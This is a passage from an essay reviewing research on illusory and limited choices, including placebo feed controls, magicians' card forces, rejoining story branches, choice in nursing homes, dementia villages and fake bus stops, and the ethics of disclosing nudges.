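| People like having the option | People who have a slider but leave it alone | No clear benefit |
| A shuffled feed is more interesting | People with a shuffled feed and no setting | No clear benefit |

The two groups that differed most in satisfaction were only about 0.13 points apart on a seven-point scale. One of them had the working slider, so even real control over the feed hardly mattered to people who looked at it for a minute.

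Most people also ignored the controls. Only 28% of those with the dummy slider used it. Hsu and colleagues estimate that using it raised the chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, and that this feeling made people a little more satisfied. But participants chose whether to use the slider. The analysis adjusted for some differences between users and non-users, such as how much they generally feel in charge of their lives, but it could have missed others.

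The effect may have been larger in 2018 because the dummy slider in that experiment was useful. The feed showed ten posts at a time, and participants could see new ones only by moving the slider. In 2025 everyone could scroll for the full minute, so the slider added less. If so, some of the satisfaction in 2018 came from a control that had a real effect, though not the one on its label.

Other experiments have produced placebo effects without offering any control. For example, people felt more immersed in a game when they were told that an AI was adapting its difficulty to them, although no such AI existed. So users' expectations can improve their experience of a system, but players who believe that an AI is adapting a game to them don't necessarily believe that they control the AI.

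Hsu and colleagues also collected data from 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds. People who had the slider and left it alone felt more in control than people without it, but they were no more satisfied with the feed. This may be partly due to the questionnaire, which measured control with two statements, "I felt in control" and one about forces beyond the person's control. Answers to the two were only loosely related. Hsu and colleagues suggest that by being in control, people who never touched the slider meant that they could have changed the feed, while people who used it meant that they had changed it. Neither statement measured whether people wanted to be looking at the feed.

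## Choices whose outcome is already fixed

A dummy slider leaves the result to chance, because nobody at the platform has decided which posts the user will see. In the example of the three doors, the housing office has already chosen the hill house, so it needs an arrangement that always leads there. Magicians have the same problem when they write down a prediction before asking a spectator to pick a card. Their techniques for controlling the result are called forces, and psychologists now use them to study how free people feel when someone else has fixed the outcome.

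Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *The apparent action causation*, divide magicians' forces into two groups. In one, the magician influences which card the spectator picks. In the other, the spectator picks freely, but the pick has no effect on the card he ends up with.

### Steering the pick

In *Influencing choice without awareness*, Olson, Amlani and colleagues (2015) tested a magician's force that steers which card a person picks. Olson, who is also a professional magician, approached people on campuses and in the streets of Vancouver. He held a deck just below each participant's eyes, asked them to choose a card by glancing at one, and flipped through the deck in about half a second. He let one card show for longer than the rest, so it was probably the only one they could see clearly. Then he asked which card they had chosen, and whether they had felt free to choose any card or felt influenced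 by him.

Olson got 103 of 105 people to choose his target card, and 91% of those 103 said they had felt free. He asked 61 of them why they had chosen that card. About half had no reason. Nineteen said they had seen only one card clearly or that theirs had stood out, which was close to the truth. At least nine of these nineteen must have felt free even though they could say roughly what had drawn them to the card, because only ten of the 103 did not report a free choice. Another eight mentioned the card's bright colour, though some of them had chosen a black card.

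Several participants later said they had felt nervous and pressured, so some may have told the magician what they thought he wanted to hear. Olson tried to reduce this by changing his clothes and manner and having an assistant ask the questions, but the results stayed much the same.

The force was far weaker on a computer. Forty-three students watched 28 rapid series of 26 cards, in which one card stayed on screen about three times as long as the others. They chose that card 30% of the time, well above the roughly 4% expected by chance but too low for a magician to rely on. After all 28 rounds, about two thirds of the students said they had felt free. Timing and the presence of a performer probably both contribute to the force's success in the street.

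Olson and colleagues distinguish forces from nudges. A housing office might think of showing one card for longer than the others as a kind of unannounced default. But a resident can move the tick on his form, while a person picking a card will find it hard to choose one they have barely seen.

### Making every pick lead to the same card

The Criss-Cross force leaves the pick alone and is closer to the three doors. The magician knows the top card of the deck, say the seven of spades. The trick then goes as follows:

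1. The spectator lifts off as many cards as he likes and puts them beside the rest. The seven is now on top of the pile he lifted off.
2. The magician places the other pile across the spectator's pile, so that the two form a cross.
3. She distracts him for a moment, for example by asking his name.
4. She lifts off the upper pile, points to the top card of the lower one and tells him to take his card.

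He takes the seven. It was on top of the deck from the start, and he would have got it wherever he had cut.

Pailhès and Kuhn performed the trick on thirty people. For thirty others, they stacked the piles the other way round, so that these people got the card they had really cut to. Only two of the thirty who got the forced card realised what had happened. The two groups rated their control over the card about equally on a scale from 0 to 100, and the data were 3.8 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

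Neither group felt very much in control, though, with an average rating of 46.8 across both. Participants explained that the experimenter had told them which card to take, or that they could not see its face. Even when the cut does determine the card, someone who can't see the faces has little influence over which one they get, so the force only had to produce a similarly modest feeling of control. People rated their freedom to cut the deck where they wanted much higher, at 78.3 on average, and they were right, because nobody interfered with the cut.

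Magicians told Pailhès and Kuhn that the pause and the distraction were the most important parts of the trick. But when Pailhès and Kuhn left out the distraction, or both the distraction and the pause, still hardly anyone saw through it. They then numbered the backs of the cards from 1 to 52 so that participants could follow the top card. Five of thirty people now understood that their cut made no difference. When the experimenter also left out the cross and just pointed to the original top card after the cut, fourteen of thirty understood. The other sixteen could see the numbers too, but they typically said they had paid no attention to them because they expected to get the card they had cut to. Participants who understood, with or without the cross, reported less control over the card than those who did not.

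Equivoque, or the magician's choice, requires no sleight of hand. The magician lays four cards in a row and wants the spectator to end up with the third. She asks him to touch two cards, then removes whichever pair doesn't include the third. She asks him to touch one of the remaining two, then removes whichever one isn't the third. She never says whether touching a card means keeping it or discarding it, so she can decide each time after seeing what he touches.

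| First touch | What the magician removes | Second touch | What the magician removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third card and one other | The two untouched cards | The third card | The untouched card |
| The third card and one other | The two untouched cards | The other card | The touched card |
| Two cards without the third | The two touched cards | The third card | The untouched card |
| Two cards without the third | The two touched cards | The other card | The touched card |

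The third card stays on the table in all four cases. In two of them, the magician treats the same gesture in opposite ways within a minute, which an attentive spectator could object to.

In the first experiment in *The Magician's Choice* (Pailhès, Kumari and Kuhn, 2021), people touched cards twice, but the magician forced the final card. The 97 people whose ratings were analysed rated their freedom to touch the cards they wanted at an average of 80.3 out of 100, and the impact of their choices on the final card at 53.1. The impact ratings were no lower when the magician treated the two touches in opposite ways. When asked about the method, no one worked out that the magician had forced the card.

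In a second experiment, fifty people went through the procedure three times in a row. Their ratings of impact did not fall reliably, but their ratings of freedom did, even though they could still touch any card. Pailhès and colleagues suggest that people sensed something outside their control without being able to say what it was. The repetition was a mild test because people rated each round before looking at the face of the card. Turning over the three of diamonds three times in a row would have given them much more reason to be suspicious.

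A third experiment used holiday destinations instead of cards, with Paris as the forced outcome. It also included a group whom the experimenter told at the start that they would get Paris. This group touched two destinations and then one, as in the trick, but the experimenter removed nothing.

| Average rating, 0 to 100 | Equivoque | Announced outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to touch the destinations they wanted | 87.1 | 76.1 |
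| Impact of their choices on the final destination | 61.8 | 44.3 |

As a baseline, people who had heard the outcome beforehand still rated the impact of their choices at 44.3, when the correct answer was 0. The trick therefore added about 17 points, a smaller effect than the 61.8 alone suggests. The comparison is imperfect because eleven of the 44 people in that group forgot the announcement. They were astonished to see Paris in the written prediction, and most of them had not touched Paris last. When Pailhès and colleagues excluded these eleven, the differences between the groups grew.

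Whether the experimenter treated both touches the same way also mattered more than it had with cards. When she did, people mostly agreed that they had chosen the destination themselves, with an average of 74.7. When she kept what they touched in one round and discarded it in the other, the average was 44.9. Some of the gap comes from people who touched Paris both times because they wanted it, but people may also watch what happens to their choice more closely when they care about the options. People liked Paris no more after the trick than after the announcement.

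### Requests that almost nobody refuses

Social psychologists can also predict what people will choose by leaving the alternatives open but making one of them socially awkward. In the induced-compliance procedure, which dates from the 1950s, an experimenter asks someone to act against her own opinion. For example, he asks a student who opposes higher tuition fees to write an essay in favour of them. In the low-choice condition, he assigns the essay. In the high-choice condition, he tells her that writing it is entirely up to her, although he would be grateful for her help. She could say no and leave, but nearly everyone in this condition writes the essay.

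The procedure tests Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their beliefs and may change the beliefs to remove the conflict. A student who had no choice can blame the experimenter for the essay, but one who thinks she chose to write it cannot, so the theory predicts that she will become more favourable to higher fees.

David Vaidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the procedure in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. People given the high-choice instructions reported feeling that they had more choice than people given the low-choice instructions, but the two groups' attitudes did not differ reliably after they wrote against their own opinion. The high-choice group's attitudes did differ from those of people who had written a neutral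 essay. Arguing for a view may therefore make people more sympathetic to it, but feeling that they chose to argue for it seems to add little.

This counts against a standard prediction of dissonance theory, but not against the claim that the instructions make people feel they have a choice, which is what matters for felt autonomy. Still, someone who has just been told that the decision is hers may give a high rating for choice partly because she is repeating what the experimenter said.

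In a related technique, someone makes a request and adds "but you are free to refuse". It became known through an experiment published in 2000, in which Nicolas Guéguen and Alexandre Pascual had a man ask strangers in the street for money for the bus. About 10% gave him some when he simply asked, and almost half did when he added that they were free to accept or refuse. In a 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies, Christopher Carpenter concluded that the technique increases compliance in most contexts.

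One explanation is that the phrase prevents reactance, since people have less reason to defend a freedom that the other person has just acknowledged. But Carpenter analyzed how many people comply, and they could do so for other reasons, such as the phrase sounding polite or making a refusal feel mean. To show that it works by making people feel free, researchers would have to measure that feeling as well as compliance. The phrase is also true at the bus stop, where the man cannot make the stranger give him money. It would be just as accurate for the office to tell the resident "you are free to choose any of the three doors", even though the choice would not change where the resident sleeps.

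### Stories whose branches rejoin

Video game writers have a financial reason to fix outcomes in advance. If every decision led to a different story, three decisions with two options each would require eight endings, and ten would require 1,024. Most players would see only one of them. It is cheaper to let the branches rejoin, so that the player makes a choice, reads something about it, and continues with the same plot as everyone else.

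Fendt, Harrison and colleagues, in *Achieving the Illusion of Agency* (2012), tested this with a short text adventure about a monster slayer named Stump Junkman, who is looking for a king's stolen crown. Players made six decisions in one of three versions:

- *Branching*: two of the six decisions led to different events. A player who chose the forest came to an overgrown path, while one who chose the mountains came to a ravine with a collapsed bridge. The text also referred back to these decisions later on.
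- *Rejoining with feedback*: the player read a description of the forest or the mountains, according to his choice, but both descriptions ended at a blocked path, and the story continued from there.
- *Rejoining with minimal feedback*: the player read the same neutral sentence whatever he chose. After choosing between a sword and a crossbow, he read "You grab your weapon and head out."

Players then answered five questions about their sense of agency. Those who had read the branching story gave higher ratings on all five than those who had received minimal feedback. The difference between the branching story and the rejoining story with feedback was statistically clear on only one question, whether different choices would have changed the story. Fendt and colleagues conclude that specific feedback preserves most of the player's sense of agency.

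The conclusion is plausible, but these data support it only weakly. The rejoining story with feedback also beat the version with minimal feedback on just one question, whether the player's actions had been important to the story's progress. If the lack of a clear difference showed that feedback was nearly as good as branching, it would also show that minimal feedback was nearly as good as specific feedback. Each version had only about fifty players, too few to establish that two versions feel the same.

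The groups also differed in their proportion of women, who made up 32 of the 52 players in the branching group but only 7 of the 54 who received specific feedback in the rejoining story. The branching group contained only people who had taken the forest route. Only the branching version mentioned earlier choices again, so its advantage may be partly due to those reminders, which a writer could add to a rejoining story with little effort.

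The feedback describing the forest and the mountains names what the player chose and shows a consequence, which provides the visible connection that Thompson's control heuristic requires. "You grab your weapon" gives no sign that the game has registered the player's choice. The subject of the decision also seems to matter. In all versions, players reported more agency when deciding where to go, how to attack a troll and whether to free a captive orc than when choosing a weapon, a way past the obstacle or a method of healing. Fendt and colleagues suspect that the first three decisions seemed to have more serious consequences or to lead to separate paths, but they had too little data to be sure.

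Feedback can hide the fact that two options lead to the same outcome only from someone who has tried just one of them. A player who goes to the forest and finds the way blocked has no reason to think the mountains would have been the same. If he starts again and goes to the mountains, he reads a new description and arrives at the same blocked path. This is the same test as leaving the caretaker's button alone for a week, but it takes only a few minutes. Two players who compare notes can find out even faster. Fendt and colleagues did not have anyone replay the story, so it is unknown how much agency players would report after a second attempt. They did ask whether people would like to play again, and players of the branching story were keener than those who had received minimal feedback. Players who have a strong feeling of choice may therefore also be more likely to replay the game and check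 whether their choice mattered.

Software can make the steering harder to notice by adapting the story during play. PaSSAGE, a system by David Thue and colleagues, estimates what a player likes and selects pieces of plot to match. The player's behaviour affects the story, but through a guess about their tastes that they may not know about. A designer who wants everyone to reach a planned event could use equivoque instead. Suppose the plot requires the player to enter a library, and the game asks her to put her hand on one of two doors. If she touches the library door, it opens. If she touches the other, she reads that there is heat behind it and has to take the library door, so her choice changes the text but not where she goes.

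In *Design Inspiration for Motivating Uncertainty in Games using Stage Magic Principles*, Kumari (2021) built equivoque into a narrative game. She compared players who had a fake choice with players who had none, then ran a longer version with four decisions that were all fake, all real, or alternately fake and real. She concludes that the technique can make players uncertain about what to decide, which she regards as part of the pleasure of a game. Pailhès and colleagues, who worked with her, also report that players can feel in control of a story when they are not.

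### Choices that people know to be empty

The spectators and players did not know that their choices were empty. Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, told people before they chose. Each of 63 students learned that they would have to proofread medical manuscripts for either two or twenty minutes. On the table lay two identical envelopes, each with a time inside, and a sign that said whether the two times were the same or different. The students were in one of three groups:

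- *Real choice*: the envelopes held different times, and the student picked one without knowing which was which.
- *Empty choice*: the student picked an envelope, but the sign said that both held the same time.
- *No choice*: the sign also said that the times were the same, and a coin toss decided between the envelopes.

The students then rated how much they controlled the length of their work, without knowing how long it would take. Those with a real choice felt more control and responsibility than the others. Those with an empty choice did not feel significantly more of either than those who had watched the coin.

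A second experiment with 244 students gave much the same result, whether or not they found out their time before answering. It added a group for whom a spinner picked between envelopes with different times. These students felt no more control than those with an empty choice, so people apparently need both to choose and to know that the options differ. Langlois and colleagues also tested whether students with an empty choice and those with no choice felt equally in control. The result was inconclusive, so an empty choice might still add a little to the sense of control. The same kind of test did show that the two groups felt equally helpless.

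Like the game-show contestant, the students with a real choice could not aim for the result they wanted. Knowing that the other envelope would have led to something else was enough to give them a sense of control. In the magic tricks and the rejoining stories, people can likewise believe that another pick would have had a different result. In the experiment, the sign removed that belief, and choosing an envelope then had no clear effect on felt control.

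Among the tricks, the closest parallel is the Paris announcement, where people also learned the truth beforehand and their ratings fell, though not to zero. The questions also differed. Langlois and colleagues asked about control over the length of the work, whereas many of the high scores in the card experiments were for the freedom to touch or cut the cards, which the tricks did not take away. Similarly, a resident who had read the floor plan could report that he was free to open any door but had no say in where he lived.

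Langlois and colleagues ask whether students would have felt as much control if they had not known whether the envelopes held the same time. Without the sign, the students would be in the same position as the resident at the three doors.

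## Small real choices inside limits set by others

Unlike the resident at the three doors, the resident of the closed district really does decide which house he gets, though only within the office's boundary. Nursing homes offer many choices like his. A resident can decide when to get up and where to put her armchair, but the management decides who washes her and whether to lock the front door. In the 1970s, psychologists began to test whether giving nursing home residents a few more of these choices would make them happier and healthier.

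### A plant, a film and a talk

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suspected that many people in nursing homes are frail partly because they have almost nothing to decide. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they tested whether giving residents decisions to make could reverse some of their decline.

Langer and Rodin ran their study in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, they chose two floors with similar residents and randomly assigned a treatment to each. The administrator then held a meeting on each floor. On the fourth floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for themselves, including how they arranged their rooms and spent their time. They could each choose a plant to look after, and they could decide whether to see a film and on which of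 two evenings. On the second floor, the administrator stressed that the staff were responsible for the residents. These residents also got plants, but the nurses handed them out and watered them, and the staff told each resident which evening to see the film.

Langer and Rodin measured happiness a week before the meetings and again three weeks after them. The average rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant. By an overall measure, 93% of the fourth-floor residents had improved, compared with 21% on the second floor. But the fourth-floor residents did not reliably report more control than before, so the experiment provides no direct evidence that they felt more autonomous. The wording of the questionnaire may explain this, because some residents said they did not understand what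 "control" meant in the question.

The main weakness of the design is that each treatment was given to only one floor. The statistical tests treated every resident as a separate case, but people on the same floor share nurses, neighbours and infections. If a particularly kind nurse had moved to the fourth floor that month, happiness there might have risen whatever the administrator said. Solving this would have required testing more floors, not more residents on the same two. The happiness figures also come from only 45 people, with a non-response rate of 51%, and the fourth floor started out 0.32 points happier than the other floor, about as much as it later gained.

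Hearing that others were in charge of their happiness may have made residents on the second floor more passive, in which case some of the difference between the floors would be harm to them rather than benefit to the other floor. A later experiment in Ohio, described in the World Database of Happiness entry *Study Banziger & Roush (1983)*, added a control group. One group of residents heard a talk about making their own decisions and got a bird feeder at their window, with instructions to tell the staff when the food ran low. Another heard that their happiness was the staff's responsibility. Banziger and Roush reported benefits for the residents with bird feeders, but the experiment had only 40 participants in three groups, so it adds only a little to the evidence.

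Rodin and Langer returned to the Connecticut home after eighteen months, and in 1977 they published the finding that made the study famous. The psychologist Christopher Green (2014) set out the number of deaths in a post to a mailing list for psychology teachers:

| Floor | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth (residents responsible) | 7 | 40 | 47 |
| Second (staff responsible) | 13 | 31 | 44 |

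About 15% of the residents on the fourth floor had died, compared with about 30% on the second. Rodin and Langer originally reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, a value that chance alone would rarely produce, but they had miscalculated. Their published correction gave a z-score of 1.74, which means chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in the nursing home trade publication McKnight's, quotes their new description of the result as "only marginally significant". Green also ran a more common test on the raw numbers, and the result again fell short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

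The odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor as on the fourth, which would be a very large effect if it were real. But there were so few deaths that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the data are consistent with a very large benefit, no benefit, or slightly worse odds on the fourth floor. This interval is also too narrow, because the calculation again ignores that there were only two floors.

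James Coyne, a clinical psychologist, wrote on Science-Based Medicine that any effect on mortality was probably spurious. *Hotels and houseplants*, in The Skeptic, goes further and concludes that there was no true effect. The data don't show that either, since a study this small could easily miss a real effect. Many people still cite the original result without the correction. When Coyne checked, Google listed 848 citations of the plant study and six of the erratum.

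Langer later summarised the study at an industry conference as showing that residents tended to live longer if they looked after a plant. But the fourth floor also had a different talk and a choice of film nights, so nobody can tell what the plants contributed. Coyne suggests that if people with plants or pets do better, it may be because their everyday habits change in ways that affect health. For example, a woman who gets up each morning to water her plant gets more exercise than one whose nurse does it for her, whether or not she feels more in charge of her life.

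### Visits that stopped

Richard Schulz ran an experiment at about the same time that separated control from company and predictability, both of which often come with it. In *Effects of Control and Predictability on the Physical and Psychological Well-Being of the Institutionalized Aged* (1976), he arranged for students to visit people in a retirement home over two months. He divided forty residents into four groups:

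- *Control*: the resident decided when the student came and how long the visit lasted.
- *Prediction*: the resident had no say, but knew in advance when the student would come.
- *Surprise*: the student dropped in unannounced.
- *No visits*: no student came.

Schulz matched the number and length of the visits in the second and third groups to those in the first. At the end, the residents who could control or predict the visits scored better on measures of health, mood and activity than the other two groups. The control group did no better than the prediction group, so for these residents, knowing when a visitor would come was apparently about as good as deciding when. With ten people in each group, though, Schulz could have missed a moderate benefit of control.

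This doesn't necessarily contradict Miller's conclusion that control over shocks and noise helps people more than just being able to predict them. She proposed that control comforts people by limiting how bad things can get. If she is right, control would add little when the event is a visit from a friendly student.

In *Long-Term Effects of Control and Predictability-Enhancing Interventions* (1978), Schulz and Barbara Hanusa reported on the residents up to three and a half years after the visits ended. The benefits had not lasted. Residents who had been able to control or predict their visits declined sharply in health and zest for life, while the other two groups stayed about the same. The size of the decline is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and some residents had died by then. Still, the decline alarmed Schulz and Hanusa enough that they discussed whether researchers should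 run such experiments at all.

The surprise group also lost its visitors but did not decline in the same way, so missing the students may not fully explain why other residents declined. The surprise group had gained less from the visits, perhaps because people who never know when someone will visit can't look forward to it or plan their week around it.

Schulz and Hanusa attributed the difference from the Connecticut home to how residents explained their good fortune. Langer and Rodin's residents had heard that they could run their own lives, and they still had their rooms and plants to look after when the researchers left. The visits depended on the students, so the residents lost control over them when the students stopped coming. This explanation is plausible, but Schulz and Hanusa proposed it after seeing both results, and the long-term benefit in Connecticut that it is partly meant to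 explain is uncertain.

A housing office could repeat the problem without meaning to if it let residents set the gardener's hours for one summer as a trial, then cancelled the arrangement. The residents would have got used to having a say, and losing it might leave them less content than neighbours who never had one.

### Choosing an option and choosing what to do

It is hard to tell which of the residents' choices mattered in the nursing-home experiments. Self-determination researchers have studied this question more directly, mostly with students and schoolchildren.

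Johnmarshall Reeve, Glen Nix and Diane Hamm (2003), in *Testing Models of the Experience of Self-Determination in Intrinsic Motivation and the Conundrum of Choice*, distinguish between option choice and action choice. In an option choice, a person picks from a list drawn up by someone else, such as a set of puzzles to work on. In an action choice, the person keeps deciding what to do, such as how to approach a puzzle, how long to stay with it and when to move on. They found that option choices did little to increase students' sense of self-determination or their interest in the puzzles, whereas continuing action choices increased both.

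They also compared several statistical models of what makes people feel self-determined. The best models relied on volition and on the feeling that one's behaviour starts with oneself. Including students' ratings of how much choice they had improved the models little. So a person can agree that she had plenty of options and still feel the activity was someone else's idea.

The film nights in Connecticut were an option choice, since residents could pick one of two evenings. Arranging a room or looking after a plant is closer to an action choice, because the resident keeps making new decisions and sees the results. In the closed district, picking one of three houses is an option choice that takes an afternoon. Being free to paint the walls, keep hens or take in a lodger afterwards could matter more to how the resident feels about living there.

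Pressure can spoil either kind of choice. In *Choice and Ego-Depletion* (2006), Arlen Moller, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan responded to experiments in which people gave up sooner on a puzzle after making a choice, which other psychologists had taken as evidence that choosing uses up self-control. In one of these experiments, the experimenter told people they could choose which side of an issue to argue, but that it would help if they took the side they disagreed with. This is much the same as the high-choice instruction in research on induced compliance. Moller and colleagues argued that a choice under such pressure is barely autonomous, so they compared it with a choice that people made without pressure.

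In three experiments, the people under pressure did worse or gave up sooner on a later task, while those who had chosen freely did not. In the third experiment, people's ratings of how self-determined they felt partly explained the difference. But Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) later tested the broader idea that self-control runs out with use, in 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants, and found almost no effect. Later performance is therefore a doubtful measure of the effects of pressure. The ratings are better evidence for the narrower claim that people feel less self-determined when someone lets them choose but makes clear what they ought to pick.

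The same thing can happen in a nursing home without an experimenter. A carer asks a woman whether she would like her bath now or after lunch. If he sighs whenever she chooses after lunch, she will soon learn to say "now", though the question will still look like a choice to anyone who overhears it.

Erika Patall, Harris Cooper and Jorgianne Civey Robinson (2008) combined the results of 41 studies in *The Effects of Choice on Intrinsic Motivation and Related Outcomes*. Intrinsic motivation is interest in doing something for its own sake, and researchers often measure it by whether people carry on with a task when they no longer have to. Giving people a choice increased it by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, so a typical person with a choice was more motivated than about 62% of those without one. Choice also increased people's effort, performance and sense of competence.

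The effect was larger for children than for adults, and larger when people made two to four choices in a row. It was smaller when people got a reward after choosing. It was largest in studies that treated the comparison group in the most controlling way, so some of the apparent benefit of choice may be the harm of being ordered about, as with the second floor in Connecticut.

Patall and colleagues also found that choices irrelevant to the task had the largest effect. In an experiment that Diana Cordova and Mark Lepper published in 1996, children played a computer game that taught arithmetic, and some could choose details that had no bearing on the arithmetic, such as the name of their spaceship. Those children enjoyed the game more and learned more from it than the others.

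This is a problem for the view that only important choices support autonomy. In *When Choice Motivates and When It Does Not* (2007), Idit Katz and Avi Assor argued that choice is motivating when the options fit people's interests and goals, when they are not too many or too complicated, and when choosing for oneself fits their culture. The result may be compatible with their account, since a nine-year-old may care about a spaceship's name even though it is irrelevant to the arithmetic. Choosing the name lets her put something of herself into the game, and she can't get it wrong. Studies with trivial choices may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to triviality.

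The more important limit is that these studies mostly measured interest in a short task that participants had already agreed to do. Letting a child name her spaceship may make her happier to do sums, but that doesn't show it would make up for having no say in which school she attends or which parent she lives with.

In a later paper, *The Role of Competence in the Effects of Choice on Motivation*, Patall, Sylvester and Han (2014) found that choosing helped people more when they felt competent at the task. Someone who no longer recognises half the dishes on a long menu may find it distressing, and may be better able to choose what she wants if a carer holds up two plates.

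### A village with one way out

De Hogeweyk, in the Dutch town of Weesp, is a nursing home for people with severe dementia that looks like a small neighbourhood. It opened in 2009 and became the model for what journalists call dementia villages. Residents live in houses of about six or seven people, set around streets, gardens and squares, with a supermarket, a restaurant and a theatre. The staff wear ordinary clothes, and they cook and shop with the residents. Residents can leave their houses, sit by the fountain or visit the shop without asking permission. The buildings form most of the boundary, and staff watch the only exit.

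Residents' choices inside the home are real. A woman who picks up a packet of biscuits in the supermarket leaves with biscuits, even if the home pays for them without involving her. She can take a different path each day and change her mind halfway, so her walk is what Reeve and colleagues call an action choice. On many conventional dementia wards, she would have only a corridor to walk in and would need staff to take her outside.

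Critics have compared De Hogeweyk to *The Truman Show*, a film about a man who doesn't know that he lives on a television set. The people who run the village object to the word "fake", and they have a point, because the shop sells food and the restaurant serves meals. When residents are unaware of something, it is mostly that the friendly man at the till is trained to look after them, that all their neighbours are also patients, or that they cannot leave by themselves. The staff could explain all this, but a resident with severe dementia might forget it within minutes. A note on a form has to disclose a default only once, whereas the staff would have to repeat their explanation several times a day, and it might upset the resident each time.

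There is little good evidence on how the village affects its residents. In a 2019 report on dementia villages, CADTH, a Canadian agency that assessed health technologies, found hardly any published research on outcomes. In *Dementia Care Redesigned* (2010), Hilde Verbeek and colleagues followed residents of small, homelike houses and of ordinary nursing-home wards in the Netherlands and found no clear overall difference in quality of life. The houses usually had no village around them, so the study did not test the freedom to walk to the shop, but it does suggest that a pleasant, domestic setting isn't enough to improve quality of life much.

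Felt autonomy is even harder to measure here. Many residents could not fill in the nine-point scales that psychologists use with students, so researchers have to rely on staff ratings or behaviour. A woman who never goes near the gate may be content in the village, may have forgotten that there is anywhere else to go, or may find the gate too far to walk to.

The imitation bus stop is a different kind of arrangement. The best-known one stood outside the Benrath Senior Centre in Düsseldorf. Some residents with dementia would set out to go home, often to houses they had left years before or to parents who had died. The staff worried that they would get lost, so the home put up a bus stop with the usual sign and bench, but no bus served it. A resident who wanted to leave would recognise the stop, sit down and wait. A carer would later come out, say that the bus was late and invite her in for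 coffee. By then she had often forgotten where she wanted to go.

She is free to walk out and sit on the bench, but waiting there won't get her home, so the stop is more like the dummy dials and dead switches of the stress experiments than like the village. It may well be kinder than a locked door or a hand on her arm. But the reports of its success come mainly from staff and journalists, and they describe residents who became calm. Staff and journalists would have less reason to report a resident who grew angry because the bus never came.

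Tom Kitwood, a psychologist who influenced much of modern dementia care, would have objected to the deception. His *Dementia Reconsidered* (1997) lists ways in which carers, usually without malice, undermine a person with dementia. One is "treachery", the use of deception to distract or manipulate someone or make them comply. A critic can add that a woman who asks to go home usually wants something, such as company or her children, and that nobody finds out what it is if she sits at the stop until the wish fades.

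Ian James and colleagues took a more permissive view in *Lying to People with Dementia* (2006). Almost all the care staff they surveyed said they lied to residents, typically to spare them distress. For example, a widow who keeps asking where her husband is may grieve afresh each time a carer tells her he has died. James and colleagues argued that staff would lie anyway and should do so only in the resident's interest, so they proposed guidelines. *What Is Truth?* (2016), an inquiry by the Mental Health Foundation, a British charity, took a position in between. It recommends starting as close to the truth as possible and moving away from it only if the truth causes unnecessary distress. A carer following this advice would ask the woman about her home and offer to walk with her before telling her that the bus was late.

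Anna Day and colleagues interviewed fourteen people with dementia for *Do People with Dementia Find Lies and Deception in Dementia Care Acceptable?* (2011). They could accept a lie if it was in the person's best interests, but much depended on whether the person would realise she was being lied to, which could be humiliating. The interviewees could still discuss the question, so they may not represent the views of people with much more severe dementia. Their test is also hard to apply because awareness can come and go, and a woman who trusts a bus timetable one day may notice the next that no bus ever comes.

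### When a small choice is worth having

The examples of the biscuits and the bus stop show why real consequences matter even when everyone means well. A choice can help a person get what she wants only if it has a result. Otherwise, it can at best stop her from wanting it. Consequences seem to matter to people without dementia too, since the students in Langlois and colleagues' study got no clear sense of control from a choice they knew was empty.

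A choice needs more than consequences, though, because the person choosing may not care about the result. The findings on trivial choices suggest that a say in small things can make an accepted activity more enjoyable. A nursing home can honestly use this by letting residents choose their curtains. The choice becomes a token when staff offer it in place of one a resident has asked for, as when she wants to see her sister and they ask whether she would like blue or green curtains. The absence of pressure matters for a similar reason. If only one answer will please the person asking, the resident learns what he wants and has little room to act on her own preference.

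The case for continuity is less secure, since it rests largely on Schulz's study of forty residents. But it fits Reeve and colleagues' finding that people benefit from deciding as they go, which they can do only if they keep the power to decide. It also fits the ordinary observation that people build habits and plans around what they can decide. If a housing office or an AI custodian might withdraw a freedom at any time, people have a reason not to rely on that freedom.

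None of this determines how large the district has to be. A retired baker who wants to potter about, buy biscuits and complain about the weather may find everything he needs in De Hogeweyk and never think about the gate. His neighbour happily spends her mornings the same way, but at four o'clock she puts on her coat because she thinks her children will be home from school. For the rest of the afternoon she wants to leave the village, and having more shops there wouldn't change that.

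## Whether nudges still work when they are disclosed

A housing office may hesitate to put a note about the default on its form if it expects residents who read the note to choose a different option. The philosopher Luc Bovens (2008) expressed this worry in *The Ethics of Nudge*, where he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark", a phrase later researchers often quote.

Bovens has two main examples of nudges. A school cafeteria puts healthy food at the start of the line because pupils are more likely to take what comes first. A company asks its employees to commit part of next year's pay rise to their pensions, since people find it easier to give up money they don't yet have. Bovens thinks both nudges might work less well if the school told pupils why the food was in that order and the company explained the psychology to its staff.

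Bovens's reason is that people tend to correct themselves when they learn about a quirk in their own behaviour. People buying a car often add an expensive radio that they would never consider buying at the same price the next day. When someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent, for example by refusing the radio. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on something they do not accept as a reason, so their choice was not fully autonomous.

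If Bovens is right, disclosure should reduce a nudge's effect towards zero. Reactance could even reverse it, since a resident who feels pushed towards the hill might choose the river house just to show that he can. But Bovens offered no experiments, and the first direct tests came several years later.

### Treatment at the end of life

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested the prediction with advance directives, forms on which people state what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. They were responding to Bovens and to a House of Lords committee, which in 2011 accepted that a government need not disclose each nudge directly if a perceptive person could spot it. The committee reasoned in part that fuller disclosure might make nudges less effective.

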